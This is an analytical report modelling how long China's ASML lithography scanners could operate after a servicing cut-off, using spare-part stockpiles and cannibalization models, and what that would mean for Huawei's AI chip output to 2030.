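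ASML's service revenue gives a rough idea of what a stockpile would cost. IO+ estimated that $1 billion to $1.5 billion of it is at risk in China, presumably per year. ChinaTalk's figure is much higher: it says servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25% of a toolmaker's income. That can't be right for ASML, which expects all its sales in China, including new machines, to make up only about 20% of its revenue in 2026. The 25% may instead be servicing's share of a toolmaker's worldwide sales.

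If servicing makes up a quarter of ASML's Chinese sales too, it brings in €1.8 billion to €2 billion a year, based on the revenue forecast of €36 billion to €40 billion in The Next Web. If half of the service revenue pays for parts, three years' supply would cost between €1.3 billion and €3 billion. Chinese companies could easily afford that, since it is roughly a tenth to a quarter of what they spent on scanners in 2024 and 2025.

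Getting the parts would be harder than paying for them. A Chinese fab that ordered three years' worth at once would compete with fabs elsewhere for ASML's stock. ASML also relies heavily on refurbished parts, but a stockpiling fab has no broken parts to send back, so ASML would probably have to build new ones. The MATCH Act would give at most eight months' notice after the president signed it, which may be too short for parts that take a long time to make.

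Laser modules are the easiest parts to plan for because they wear out at a predictable rate. With the chamber life of 17 to 18 months reported in Gigaphoton's 2018 paper, one spare pair of chambers for each scanner would add about a year and a half of operation. Each laser has two chambers, so a fab with 20 scanners would need about 80 spare chambers to last three years, and the whole fleet would need about 1,400. With older chambers that last seven or eight months, those totals would more than double.

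Parts that fail at random are much harder to stock. Suppose a scanner has 200 kinds of vendor-only part, and the fab stores enough of each to be fairly sure that the supply will last three years. Even a stockpile that large can lack the one part that the fab needs.

| Chance that each kind of part lasts | Chance that none of the 200 runs out |
|---|---|
| 95% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 82% |

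Even if a fab had a 99% chance of not running out of each part, it would probably still run out of at least one. That shortage could stop a scanner even if the fab had plenty of other parts, unless it could take the missing part from another machine.

Fabs could reduce this risk by sharing spare parts. If ten fabs each need one replacement of a certain sensor a year on average, each would have to keep four to be 99% sure of having enough for a year, or 40 in total. If all ten drew on a common stock, 18 would give the same assurance. ASML's worldwide inventory works this way now. Beijing could set up something similar, but the chipmakers are competitors, and each would have to reveal how often its machines break down.

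### Second-hand parts and upgraded scanners

Some Chinese fabs already get scanner parts without ASML. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC and other state-backed chipmakers had been upgrading older ASML machines for about a year. According to a summary of the findings in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, the fabs bought wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems on secondary markets. Some of these parts came from machines previously used outside China, and others from suppliers operating in legal grey areas.

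Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts. Export rules limit how far ASML itself can improve these scanners. The fabs wanted the engineers to improve overlay, stability and speed, which is harder than restoring a scanner after a fault.

If the report is accurate, independent engineers can sometimes recalibrate a scanner after replacing a major part. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, Washington restricted software that could unlock DUV machines for multi-patterning in December 2024, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept finding their own ways to make 7 nm chips on older ASML equipment.

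Nobody has published overlay or yield figures for the upgraded scanners. ASML continued to provide basic maintenance for machines of this type, so its engineers may have fixed some of the faults that followed the upgrades. The trade can't be converted into months of operation because there are no figures for its size. A dismantled ASML scanner yields only one projection lens and two wafer stages.

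The supply of lenses matters most, because China can't make good replacements. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an immersion scanner the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng helped develop uses lenses from the German firm Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses came out of old ASML machines, someone in China can obtain the part that is hardest to replace, but each lens used in a new Chinese scanner is no longer available for repairs.

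China's EUV programme draws on the same second-hand market. According to AI Futures Project, the programme's prototype contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines and others bought second-hand through chains of intermediaries. After a cut-off, the programme would bid against fabs that needed some of those parts to stay in production.

The Financial Times's reporting deserves more weight than the unverified Asia Times story of a scanner broken by dismantling, which suggests that such work is beyond local engineers. Both could be true, because copying a scanner means dismantling most of it, whereas a repair usually means replacing one module. AI Futures Project also cites a Reuters report that about 100 recent graduates in the EUV programme take components apart to copy them and earn bonuses for putting them back together, which suggests that reassembly doesn't always work.

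### Engineers, lasers and photoresist

Engineers are also a reserve, and unlike spare parts, they become more useful with practice. The independent engineers already upgrade scanners without ASML, and ASML would find it hard to stop its own former staff from helping too. AI Futures Project says that privacy laws limit how well ASML can track former staff, and that it struggles to enforce their contracts once they are in China.

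But the most skilled people are scarce. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, seven industry experts named technical know-how as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. Sources in the EUV programme said the prototype would have been almost impossible to build without former ASML employees. Chinese scanner makers want the same people, which supports CNAS's argument about competing demands. Routine maintenance wouldn't need many of them, though.

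Whether a fab could still get laser parts would depend on which company made its lasers. Washington could stop Cymer's deliveries from California without asking the Netherlands or Japan, but Gigaphoton could keep supplying parts if Tokyo allowed it and Washington didn't override that decision. A fab with Gigaphoton lasers might then keep its light source working even after losing ASML's engineers, while a fab with Cymer lasers would have to find copied parts or replace whole lasers. There are no public figures on how many Chinese scanners use each brand.

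Beijing RSLaser is the main Chinese alternative, but there is no public data on how long its parts last in a busy fab. According to The Next Web, UBS analysts compared patents on light sources and lasers and concluded that China is roughly where ASML was in 2004. Their comparison focused on EUV, so it is only a rough guide to DUV lasers. If Chinese laser chambers lasted only as long as Gigaphoton's did in 2006, fabs would have to replace them every five to eight months and would use two to three and a half times as many as with the 2018 model.

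Even a fully stocked fab would need new supplies of photoresist, which doesn't keep well enough to store for years. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). The MATCH Act is aimed at equipment, so Japanese companies could presumably keep selling resist to China. If Japan stopped them, fabs could run out within months, as Jinhua did with its imported materials, even if their scanners still worked.

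### When Chinese scanners could take over

China's reserves need to last only until its own scanners can replace imported ones. The table compares a 2027 cut-off with forecasts of when that might happen.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Years after a 2027 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, in The Next Web | High-volume manufacturing of immersion machines | 2028–2031 | 1–4 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, in AI Futures Project | DUV machines made entirely in China | By 2030 | Up to 3 |
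| AI Futures Project, from ASML's machines | 7 nm-capable machines in large-scale use | 2033–2036 | 6–9 |
| AI Futures Project, from industry history | 7 nm-capable machines in large-scale use | 2032–2038 | 5–11 |
| James | First viable 7 nm-capable machine | 2038 | 11 |

The forecasts differ partly because they describe different machines. UBS doesn't specify how fine a pattern the scanners must print, while the later dates are for scanners good enough for 7 nm chips. China could reach UBS's milestone around 2030 and the 7 nm one several years later. James's date is the last year in AI Futures Project's range, so it may not be an independent estimate.

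AI Futures Project bases its first set of dates on how long ASML took to make similar progress. It judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as advanced as ASML's 2007 machines. ASML introduced the 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di eight years after 2007, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began commercial 7 nm production after eleven. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036 for China. The second method takes two milestones in the history of SMEE, China's oldest scanner maker, and adds the 27 to 30 years that the industry took to get from early DUV machines to 7 nm production.

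Both methods assume that China will move at ASML's pace. That may be too pessimistic, because ASML had to discover what works and its customers didn't need 7 nm machines any sooner. China also has generous state funding and increasingly capable AI to help with the engineering. But Chinese suppliers have less experience with optics than Zeiss, and Chinese fabs have been reluctant to try local scanners while they could buy better ones from ASML.

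A cut-off would end that reluctance. *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) reports that analysts saw little danger to ASML's dominance from Chinese scanners unless the US stepped in. @lithos_graphein similarly points out that even Nikon, whose immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, can't get them into advanced fabs. A Chinese company would face the same obstacle as long as its customers could choose ASML.

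China already makes its own scanners, but very few. Shanghai Aishengna began making immersion machines in July 2026 for delivery to major Chinese chipmakers that year, according to a source cited by The Straits Times. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

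SMIC is testing the Yuliangsheng scanner, and Huawei is trying it on its own production lines, Stanciuc reports. Huawei also invests in the suppliers and helps them get their machines into fabs. Lin Qingyuan, a Bernstein analyst, compares Huawei's role to project management and says someone must coordinate thousands of suppliers and customers. Neither SMIC nor Huawei has published results, so outsiders don't know how accurate the scanner is or how often it breaks down.

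At five scanners a year, China would build 25 from 2026 to 2030. That is too few to replace the whole fleet, but they could make a difference to AI chip production. If each did half as much work as an ASML machine, the 25 would equal about 12 ASML machines, enough to expose roughly 10,000 advanced wafers a month. By Fedasiuk and Torres's numbers, 59–74% of the exposures on a 7 nm wafer are for layers that need only one exposure. Chinese scanners could take over many of those layers, so fabs could reserve their best ASML machines, and the parts that fit them, for the dozen or so layers that need multi-patterning.

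## Calculating how long a fleet lasts with stockpiles and cannibalization

Nobody outside the industry can calculate how long China's ASML scanners would last, because the failure rates and the stocks of parts are secret. A simple model can still show which of these unknowns matter most. In a hypothetical fleet that begins a cut-off with a year's supply of spares, half the scanners stop within about 20 months if engineers never take parts from one to repair another, but this takes about four and a half years if they can do so freely. Cannibalization does little for parts that wear out on a schedule, though, and even a large stockpile is useless to a fab that can't calibrate a scanner after a repair.

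### A model fleet of 100 scanners

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese fabs own 100 identical scanners. Each scanner has five different parts that only the vendor supplies, and it stops working if any of them fails. Each part fails at random, on average once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. The fabs have 20 spares of each part and cannot get more.

At first, engineers replace each failed part from the stock, and all 100 scanners keep running. The fleet uses 0.2 × 100 = 20 parts of each kind a year, so

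time until the stock runs out = 20 / (0.2 × 100) = 1 year

How long a stockpile lasts depends on the number of spares per machine. @lithos_graphein estimates that China has 350 working scanners, and a fleet of that size would need 70 spares of each kind to last as long. A complete idle scanner supplies one spare of every kind, so 20 idle machines would extend the model fleet's stockpile to two years.

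The year is only an average. By chance, some kinds of part would fail more often than expected, so the first of the five stocks would typically run out after about nine months. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that all five run out after exactly one year.

Without cannibalization, each further failure stops a scanner for good. A scanner has five parts that can fail, so it stops at a rate of 5 × 0.2 = 1 per year. The share of the fleet still running t years after the stock runs out is

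share running = exp(−t)

With perfect cannibalization, engineers can move any part to any scanner at once and without damage. The share is then about

share running = exp(−0.2t)

| Years after the stock runs out | Without cannibalization | With perfect cannibalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 14% | 67% |
| 3 | 5% | 55% |
| 5 | 1% | 37% |
| Time until half have stopped | 0.7 years | 3.5 years |

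The difference is so large because a stopped scanner still contains four good parts. Suppose five scanners each lose a different part. Without cannibalization, all five sit idle. But engineers can use the four good parts from one scanner to repair the other four. Five failures then disable one scanner instead of five, and the fleet lasts five times as long.

The gain would be larger with more kinds of part. If the same number of failures were spread evenly over 20 kinds, perfect cannibalization would make the fleet last 20 times as long, and half of it would still be running after 14 years. No real fleet does this well. *Modeling of Cannibalization* (2004), a textbook chapter on spare parts, describes the method as consolidating the "holes" left by missing parts into as few machines as possible, and treats the resulting availability as an upper limit.

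Even the 82% in the table is slightly too high for 100 scanners. It is calculated as if all five kinds of part fail equally often, but in practice one kind would, by chance, fail more often than the others and limit how many scanners could run. Allowing for this lowers the share running after one year to about 77%.

Engineers can also choose which machines go without good parts. *The reliability of multicomponent systems subject to cannibalization* (Simon, 1972) extended an earlier theory by Hirsch, Meisner and Boll, in which engineers shift each shortage to where it does the least harm. A fab could move its best wafer tables and sensors to the scanners that print multi-patterned layers and leave the worn ones in scanners that print coarse layers.

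### What other fleets have gained

Most of the evidence on cannibalization comes from military aircraft. *Military Aircraft* (2001), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a controlled experiment in 1987 in which the US Army made helicopter units stop cannibalizing. The share of helicopters ready to fly dropped by more than 25 percent, then recovered when the units started again. These units presumably still received new parts, so the experiment measured how much cannibalization helps during ordinary shortages, not after a complete cut-off.

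A wartime simulation comes closer to a cut-off. *Test of the Dyna-METRIC Aircraft Readiness and Sustainability Assessment Model* (Rose, 1984) used two computer models to estimate how long a US helicopter fleet in Europe could fly all its planned hours. The army could repair some broken parts, but no new ones would arrive within the 120 days simulated. Depending on the model, the fleet met its plan for 39 or 40 days without cannibalization and 70 to 72 days with unlimited cannibalization.

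That is an improvement of about 80%, far less than the fivefold gain in the scanner example, even though the helicopters had 334 kinds of part. The main reason seems to be that one part, an amplifier in the stability control system, ran out long before most of the others, and swapping parts between helicopters can't help much when they all lack the same one. To keep flying for the full 120 days with unlimited cannibalization, the army needed more of only six kinds of part, and the amplifier accounted for 99% of the cost.

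The scanner model behaves the same way. Suppose one kind of part fails 0.6 times a year and the other four fail 0.1 times each. The total is still one failure per scanner per year, so without cannibalization the fleet lasts as long as before. But with perfect cannibalization, half the fleet stops after 1.2 years instead of 3.5. In general, cannibalization can multiply the fleet's life by at most the total failure rate divided by the failure rate of the part that fails most often.

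Uneven stocks have a similar effect. If the fabs had 100 spares, 25 of each of four kinds and none of the fifth, scanners would begin to stop on the first day, and only 82 of the 100 scanners would be running after a year. A balanced stock of the same size would have kept them all running.

Two other simulations model temporary shortages. *A Hierarchical Coloured Petri Net Model of Fleet Maintenance with Cannibalisation* simulates 50 aircraft with ten parts each over five years. Repair shops fix failed parts and return them, but there are no spares to use in the meantime.

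| Policy | Share of time aircraft were fit to fly |
|---|---|
| No cannibalization | 70.5% |
| One donor aircraft at a time, changed every 30 days | 85.0% |
| Unlimited cannibalization | 87.6% |

A single donor thus brought most of the benefit. It helped more than buying one spare of every part, which raised the figure to only 80.8% without cannibalization. Maintenance costs rose by 15% with the donor and by 19% with unlimited cannibalization. More missions ended in a breakdown, but only because more aircraft took off, and the chance that a mission failed once it had started hardly changed.

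Diaz, Muñoz-Añasco and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation model for the study of maintenance actions*, found a smaller gain from cannibalization in a fleet of ten machines whose parts arrived 30 days late. The average share of machines in working order rose from 88.9% to 94.1%, but the share still fell to between 30% and 40% at the worst moments. Replacing parts before they failed raised the average to 99.5%, though a fab can do that only while it has spare parts.

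### Parts that engineers can't move

Cannibalization works only if a part from one machine fits another and the second machine then works properly. Some parts are harder to move than others, even on aircraft designed for quick repairs. *A Model to Study* (Hoover, Jondrow and colleagues, 2002) cites an estimate that about a quarter of the parts on an F-16 fighter are hard to cannibalize, compared with only ten or so parts on an A-10 attack aircraft.

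Calibration may be the hardest step in replacing a scanner part. A fab might be able to install a new sensor with its factory settings but not get a used one working in a different scanner. The table is based on the assumption that engineers can still install spares from the stockpile but can't move some of the five kinds of part between scanners.

| Kinds of part that can't be moved | Running 1 year after the stock runs out | Running after 2 years | Time until half have stopped |
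|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 82% | 67% | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 67% | 45% | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 55% | 30% | 1.2 years |
| 4 | 45% | 20% | 0.9 years |
| 5 | 37% | 14% | 0.7 years |

If only one kind of part can't be moved between scanners, the fleet lasts just as long, because the scanners stopped by that part become donors for the other four kinds. Each additional immovable kind shortens the fleet's life considerably. Rose found something similar when he let engineers swap only 104 of the 334 kinds of helicopter part. The fleet met its plan for 42 to 45 days, barely longer than with no cannibalization.

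Differences between models also matter because they split the fleet into smaller groups. *Technical Note—Cannibalization Policies for Multistate Systems* distinguishes limits on cannibalization set by part types from those set by the owner's policy. China faces both, since it has several scanner models and its chipmakers compete with one another. If two scanners could exchange parts only with each other, on average half would still be running a year after their spares ran out. In a group of six, the size of China's NXT:2000i fleet, a little under two-thirds would be. Diaz and colleagues also found that cannibalization helped small fleets less.

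### Damage and extra work

Taking a part out of a working machine can cause damage. GAO gives the example of a cockpit gauge that mechanics can't remove without also removing its wiring, which wears out with repeated removal. A scanner's optics and position sensors are probably at least as delicate.

It is easy to add this risk to the model. When a scanner stops, one of its five parts has already failed and engineers try to save the other four. If they ruin a fraction d of those, each donor makes up for 5 − 4d failures instead of five. The fleet suffers one failure per running scanner a year, so it shrinks at a rate of

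1 / (5 − 4d) per year

If engineers ruin a quarter of the parts they remove, half the fleet stops after 2.8 years. If they ruin half of the parts, that time falls to 2.1 years, which is still three times as long as without cannibalization. Damaging parts during removal is therefore a smaller problem than having one part that fails much more often than the rest.

Cannibalization also takes more work than an ordinary repair. A mechanic normally removes one part and installs another, but has to do both twice if the part comes from a donor aircraft that will fly again. The US Navy and Air Force reported about 850,000 cannibalizations from 1996 to 2000, which took 5.3 million extra hours of work. In 2000, each one added about five hours in the Navy and seven in the Air Force.

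Moving a scanner part would probably take much longer, mainly because of calibration. In the model fleet, engineers would move about 70 parts in the first year after the stock ran out. If each failure kept a scanner out of production for two weeks, the machines that were not donors would be available 96% of the time. To account for the donors, Hoover and colleagues multiply this figure by the share of machines still in service, which here gives 0.82 × 0.96, or 79% of the fleet's original output. The delays reduce output far less than the loss of the donors does, provided the fabs have enough skilled people.

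They might need more of those people than the model suggests. Some cannibalization happens because mechanics without good test equipment look for faults by swapping parts until the machine works. In one case GAO describes, mechanics removed or reinstalled a component of a Navy jamming aircraft 16 times in six days, across four aircraft. Without ASML's diagnostic help, Chinese engineers might have to work this way too, and each unnecessary swap would risk further damage.

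Machines stripped for parts can also become too incomplete to rebuild. GAO found Navy fighters that had not flown for two and a half to nearly five years. One lacked more than 400 parts, and the Navy expected to pay about $568,000 to reassemble it even if its squadron supplied all the missing parts. Fabs would face a similar loss if they stripped scanners and the US government later allowed ASML to return.

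A fab that expects to cannibalize would also need a different stockpile. To fly for 120 days without cannibalization, Rose's helicopter fleet needed $43 million of additional parts, spread over roughly 100 to 160 kinds. With cannibalization, it needed about $20 million, nearly all for amplifiers. *Estimating Aircraft Recoverable Spares Requirements with Cannibalization of Designated Items* (Gaver, Isaacson and Abell, 1993) reports that the US Air Force marked which parts were relatively easy to move, and planned its wartime stocks on the assumption that mechanics could concentrate shortages in as few aircraft as possible. *Modeling of Cannibalization* warns that stocks planned this way tend to do badly if mechanics then don't cannibalize. A Chinese fab that saved money by storing only a few kinds of part would run short of the others if it couldn't calibrate parts taken from other machines.

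### Parts that wear out

The calculations so far assume that every part fails at random. Research on spare parts commonly makes this assumption, but *Dedicated maintenance and repair shop control for spare parts networks* (2023) points out that it often fits real demand poorly. Laser chambers, for example, wear out on a fairly regular schedule.

Suppose each of the 100 scanners needs a new consumable once a year, with replacements spread evenly over the year. The fabs again have 20 spares, but the fleet now uses 100 a year, so the stock lasts ten weeks. After that, scanners stop one after another as their consumables expire. One year after the cut-off, only the 20 that received spares are still running, and they all stop within another ten weeks.

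Cannibalization can't prevent this, because it only redistributes the life left in the consumables. When the stock runs out, the consumables in the machines have six months left on average, or 50 scanner-years in total. A country that needed all its scanners would be in serious trouble within months. If it needed fewer, the fabs could park half the scanners and use their consumables to run the other half for a year. They could also run 25 scanners for two years or ten for five, as long as the parts didn't age in storage.

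Wear-out can also delay the decline. Suppose a part lasts five years on average but rarely fails early (k = 3 in the Weibull formula from earlier). For a fleet that starts with new machines, the table compares the share of these original parts that have failed with the share for parts that have the same average life but fail at random.

| Age of the fleet | Random failure | Wear-out (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
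| 1 year | 18% | 1% |
| 3 years | 45% | 14% |
| 5 years | 63% | 51% |
| 7 years | 75% | 86% |

A stock of 20 spares for 100 new machines would last more than three years instead of one. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) notes that a particle accelerator may not need its first spare for years, and that the replacements can fail too.

About half of China's scanners arrived in 2024 and 2025. If their long-lived parts wear out in this way, the fleet could look healthy for several years after a cut-off and then decline quickly. Cannibalization would help less by then, because the donors' parts would be as old as the ones they replaced. Diaz and colleagues warn that reusing parts near the end of their lives makes cannibalization less effective.

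### Which assumptions lead to which forecast

The next table measures time from the cut-off, so most cases include a first year in which the fabs run on their stockpiles. The second row ignores failures of every part except the consumable.

| Assumption | Running after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs can't install or calibrate vendor-only parts, so the stock is useless | 37% | 14% | 5% | 1% |
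| An annual consumable with no substitute, 20 spares | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Usable stock, no cannibalization | 100% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| Usable stock, two of the five kinds can't be moved | 100% | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| No stock, perfect cannibalization | 82% | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| Usable stock, perfect cannibalization | 100% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| The same, but parts fail half as often | 100% | 100% | 90% | 74% |

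The first two rows match CNAS's one-year forecast. In both, the fab either can't complete the repairs or can't replace a part that every scanner needs. The last three rows look more like the slow decline that market analysts expect. They apply if Chinese engineers can do most of the toolmaker's work, as ASML's Christophe Fouquet suggested somebody would.

A higher failure rate could also produce a fast collapse. Let u be the average number of failures per scanner per year that nobody in China can repair, whether with a spare, a copied part or a part from a donor scanner. If these failures are random, the share of scanners still running after t years is exp(−ut), so each forecast implies a value of u.

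| Forecast | Unrepairable failures per scanner per year |
|---|---|
| 90% of scanners stop within six months | 4.6 |
| 95% stop within a year | 3.0 |
| Half stop within a year | 0.7 |
| Half stop within five years | 0.14 |

The experts who told ChinaTalk that all ASML's machines would be inoperable within a year are in effect predicting about three unrepairable failures per scanner per year, unless they expect the machines to stop for lack of a consumable. Someone who expects half the fleet to survive for five years is predicting about one such failure per scanner every seven years. These failure rates differ by a factor of about 20, and ASML could largely estimate the actual rate from its repair records.

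The other main question is whether fabs can calibrate a scanner after a major repair. A Chinese fab could find out before any cut-off by moving a wafer stage from one scanner to another without ASML's help and measuring the overlay. The Financial Times's report on second-hand upgrades makes the first row of the scenario table less likely but does not rule out the second. Even a fab with excellent engineers would lose its scanners in little more than a year if it used up its laser modules and could not buy or copy more.

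## What the estimates imply for China's AI chip supply to 2030

China could lose most of its immersion scanners by 2030 and still make as many AI chips as it does now, because making them takes only a handful of scanners. Losing vendor maintenance would mainly reduce growth in output. Without a cut-off, Huawei could make roughly 14 to 20 times as much AI computing power in 2030 as in 2026 if Chinese memory production expands very quickly. With a cut-off in mid-2027, the rough upper limit calculated below is three to six times as much, depending on how fast the scanners fail. Memory would probably limit output before logic dies did.

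### Output without a cut-off

The AI chip a customer buys is a package that holds one or more logic dies, which do the calculations, with memory beside them. Some forecasters count dies, while others count packages, dollars or computing power, so their figures can look further apart than they are.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025.

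| Chip | Number in 2026 | Logic dies in each | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Two of about 4 cm² | LPDDR, a slower and more plentiful type |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Two of about 6.65 cm² | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Two of about 4 cm² | HBM, Chinese for 240,000 chips and smuggled for 80,000 |

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on the computing power of the H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

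Fedasiuk and Torres give Huawei's target for 2026 as 1.6 million dies, but the chips on this list need 3 million, including 1.5 million for the 950PRs alone. Part of the difference comes from dies that Huawei already had. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. The paper's shipment figures imply that Huawei's chips used about 2 million dies in 2024 and 2025. If all of those came from TSMC, about 900,000 TSMC dies were left, almost exactly enough for 430,000 910Cs.

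That still leaves 2.1 million dies for the 950s, most of which SMIC would have to make. Huawei may have raised its plans since it set the target, or Epoch AI's estimate may be too high. According to a Bloomberg report carried by IEEE ComSoc, Huawei's projections for 2026 include dies in its inventory, so the target doesn't measure only new production. The projections also depend on Huawei's own estimates of yield.

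Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026. So from 2027, nearly all of Huawei's AI dies will have to come from Chinese fabs, unless it finds another way to buy from TSMC. A cut-off in mid-2027 would come soon after that stock ran out.

Forecasts for later years differ widely. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives median and high forecasts for Huawei. Bernstein's *伯恩斯坦-中国AI芯片大报告* covers all Chinese suppliers and forecasts that their share of the home market will rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% by 2027. The dollar figures in the table come from AIgazine's *China AI chip market*, a summary of Bernstein's forecast.

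| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | 2 million chips | – | – |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | 4 million chips | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Huawei with only Chinese HBM | 0.12 million H100-equivalents (calculated) | – | About 1 million H100-equivalents | 12–18 million H100-equivalents, on optimistic assumptions |
| Bernstein, all Chinese suppliers | – | $39 billion | $91 billion | – |

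At $20,000 each, which is Epoch AI's guess at the price of a 950DT, $91 billion would buy about 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 amounts to only about a million of Huawei's planned Ascend 960s. Bernstein covers more companies, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. Bernstein named fab capacity and advanced packaging as the main bottlenecks in 2025, while Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues name HBM. If Bernstein is right, a decline in the fabs would reduce AI chip output much more directly.

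Estimates of China's advanced fab capacity also differ widely. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call this conservative. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* puts the whole country's capacity at less than 20,000, and reports that China is targeting 100,000 within one or two years and another 500,000 by 2030. Shilov's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a UBS estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 for 2025, but that estimate includes less advanced chips, back to the 28 nm generation.

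TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that three new fabs dedicated to Huawei's chips would open by the end of 2026 and could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. Huawei denies planning its own fabs.

Huawei is developing new AI chips quickly but can't make enough to meet demand. It plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). At the September event where it announced these plans, Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, admitted that capacity was too tight to satisfy even Chinese customers, the Taiwanese news site SETN reports. Huawei also cut its planned 960 system from 15,488 linked chips to 4,096, which experts quoted by SETN attribute to shortages of production capacity and HBM.

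### Two paths after a cut-off

Suppose every foreign toolmaker withdrew from China in mid-2027. In a fast decline, the fabs' capacity would halve every year. In a slow decline, stocks of parts would keep capacity steady for two years, and then it would fall by 18% a year, as in the earlier fleet model with perfect cannibalization. These paths illustrate what pessimists and optimists about servicing seem to have in mind, and are not forecasts.

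| End of | Fast decline | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 71% | 100% |
| 2028 | 35% | 100% |
| 2029 | 18% | 91% |
| 2030 | 9% | 74% |

AI chips run for years in data centres, so total production over the period also matters. From mid-2027 to the end of 2030, the fabs would make 38% as many wafers in the fast decline as at steady capacity, and 94% as many in the slow decline.

Yield would probably fall too. Suppose 30% of the 910C's 6.65 cm² dies work at the cut-off, and the density of defects then rises by 10% a year. The yield formula used earlier implies that the share of working dies in the smaller Ascend 950 would fall from 48% at the cut-off to 36% at the end of 2030. Each wafer would then produce a quarter fewer working 950 dies, compared with 38% fewer 910C dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei switched to smaller dies to improve its yield. The switch would also make its yield less sensitive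 to poor maintenance.

The fabs would also stop expanding. SMIC's advanced capacity grows by about a third a year in the figures from Patel and colleagues. If that growth continued, capacity would reach 274% of its mid-2027 level by the end of 2030.

| End of 2030, with mid-2027 = 100 | Fast decline | Slow decline | No cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 9 | 74 | 274 |
| Working 950 dies | 7 | 56 | 274 |

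In the slow-decline scenario, China would make about a fifth as many working dies as it would without a cut-off. Lost expansion would account for four-fifths of the shortfall, and most of that lost expansion would come from the ban on new machines rather than the end of servicing. Chinese fabs could still expand a little by installing stored scanners or buying Chinese ones, if they could get them working without ASML.

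Process development could also slow down. According to industry sources cited in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025), toolmakers sometimes did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese customers before October 2022. But SMIC's next process would provide only a small part of the improvement Huawei plans. Huawei wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as powerful as the 950, while Epoch AI expects SMIC's newer process to increase transistor density by only 20%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from larger dies or more dies per chip. If performance rises in line with the number of transistors, each 970 will need about 3.3 times as much silicon as a 950, and the same supply of wafers will make far fewer chips.

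### How few scanners AI chips need

The two paths assume that the fabs would cut every product equally. The fabs could instead protect AI chips and make less of everything else.

The earlier estimate that five or six scanners could print Huawei's 1.6 million large dies assumed SMIC uses an immersion scanner for every layer. If older dry scanners print the coarse layers, each of the 67,000 wafers a year might need only 50 immersion exposures, or about 3.3 million a year in total. If each immersion scanner makes 1.2 million exposures a year, half the theoretical maximum, three would be enough.

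Huawei's newer chips need even fewer wafers. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 4 cm². Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages worked for earlier Ascend chips. With the same figure for the 950,

140 dies × 48% yield ÷ 2 dies per chip × 80% ≈ 27 finished chips per wafer

These 27 chips have about as much computing power as 14 H100s. The next table uses that ratio for 2026 and 2028, and adds 20% for higher transistor density in 2030. All the scanners run at half their theoretical speed.

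| Annual output | Wafers a year | Scanners, at 50 exposures per wafer | Scanners, at 100 exposures per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million large dies | 67,000 | 3 | 6 |
| All Ascend 950s in 2026 | 40,000 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 | 74,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 | 0.7–1.1 million | 31–46 | 61–92 |
| China's target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month | 1.2 million | 50 | 100 |

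If China's fleet stayed at about 343 immersion scanners until the cut-off, about 30 would be left at the end of 2030 after a fast decline, or about 255 after a slow one. Even 30 would be several times as many as Huawei's current output requires. The growth in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario would require more than 30, but 255 would be enough.

The target of adding another 500,000 wafers a month by 2030 looks doubtful even without a cut-off. Producing those wafers and the first 100,000 would require 300 to 600 scanners for advanced chips alone. The low end of that range is roughly the total number of scanners China owns, and the high end is many more.

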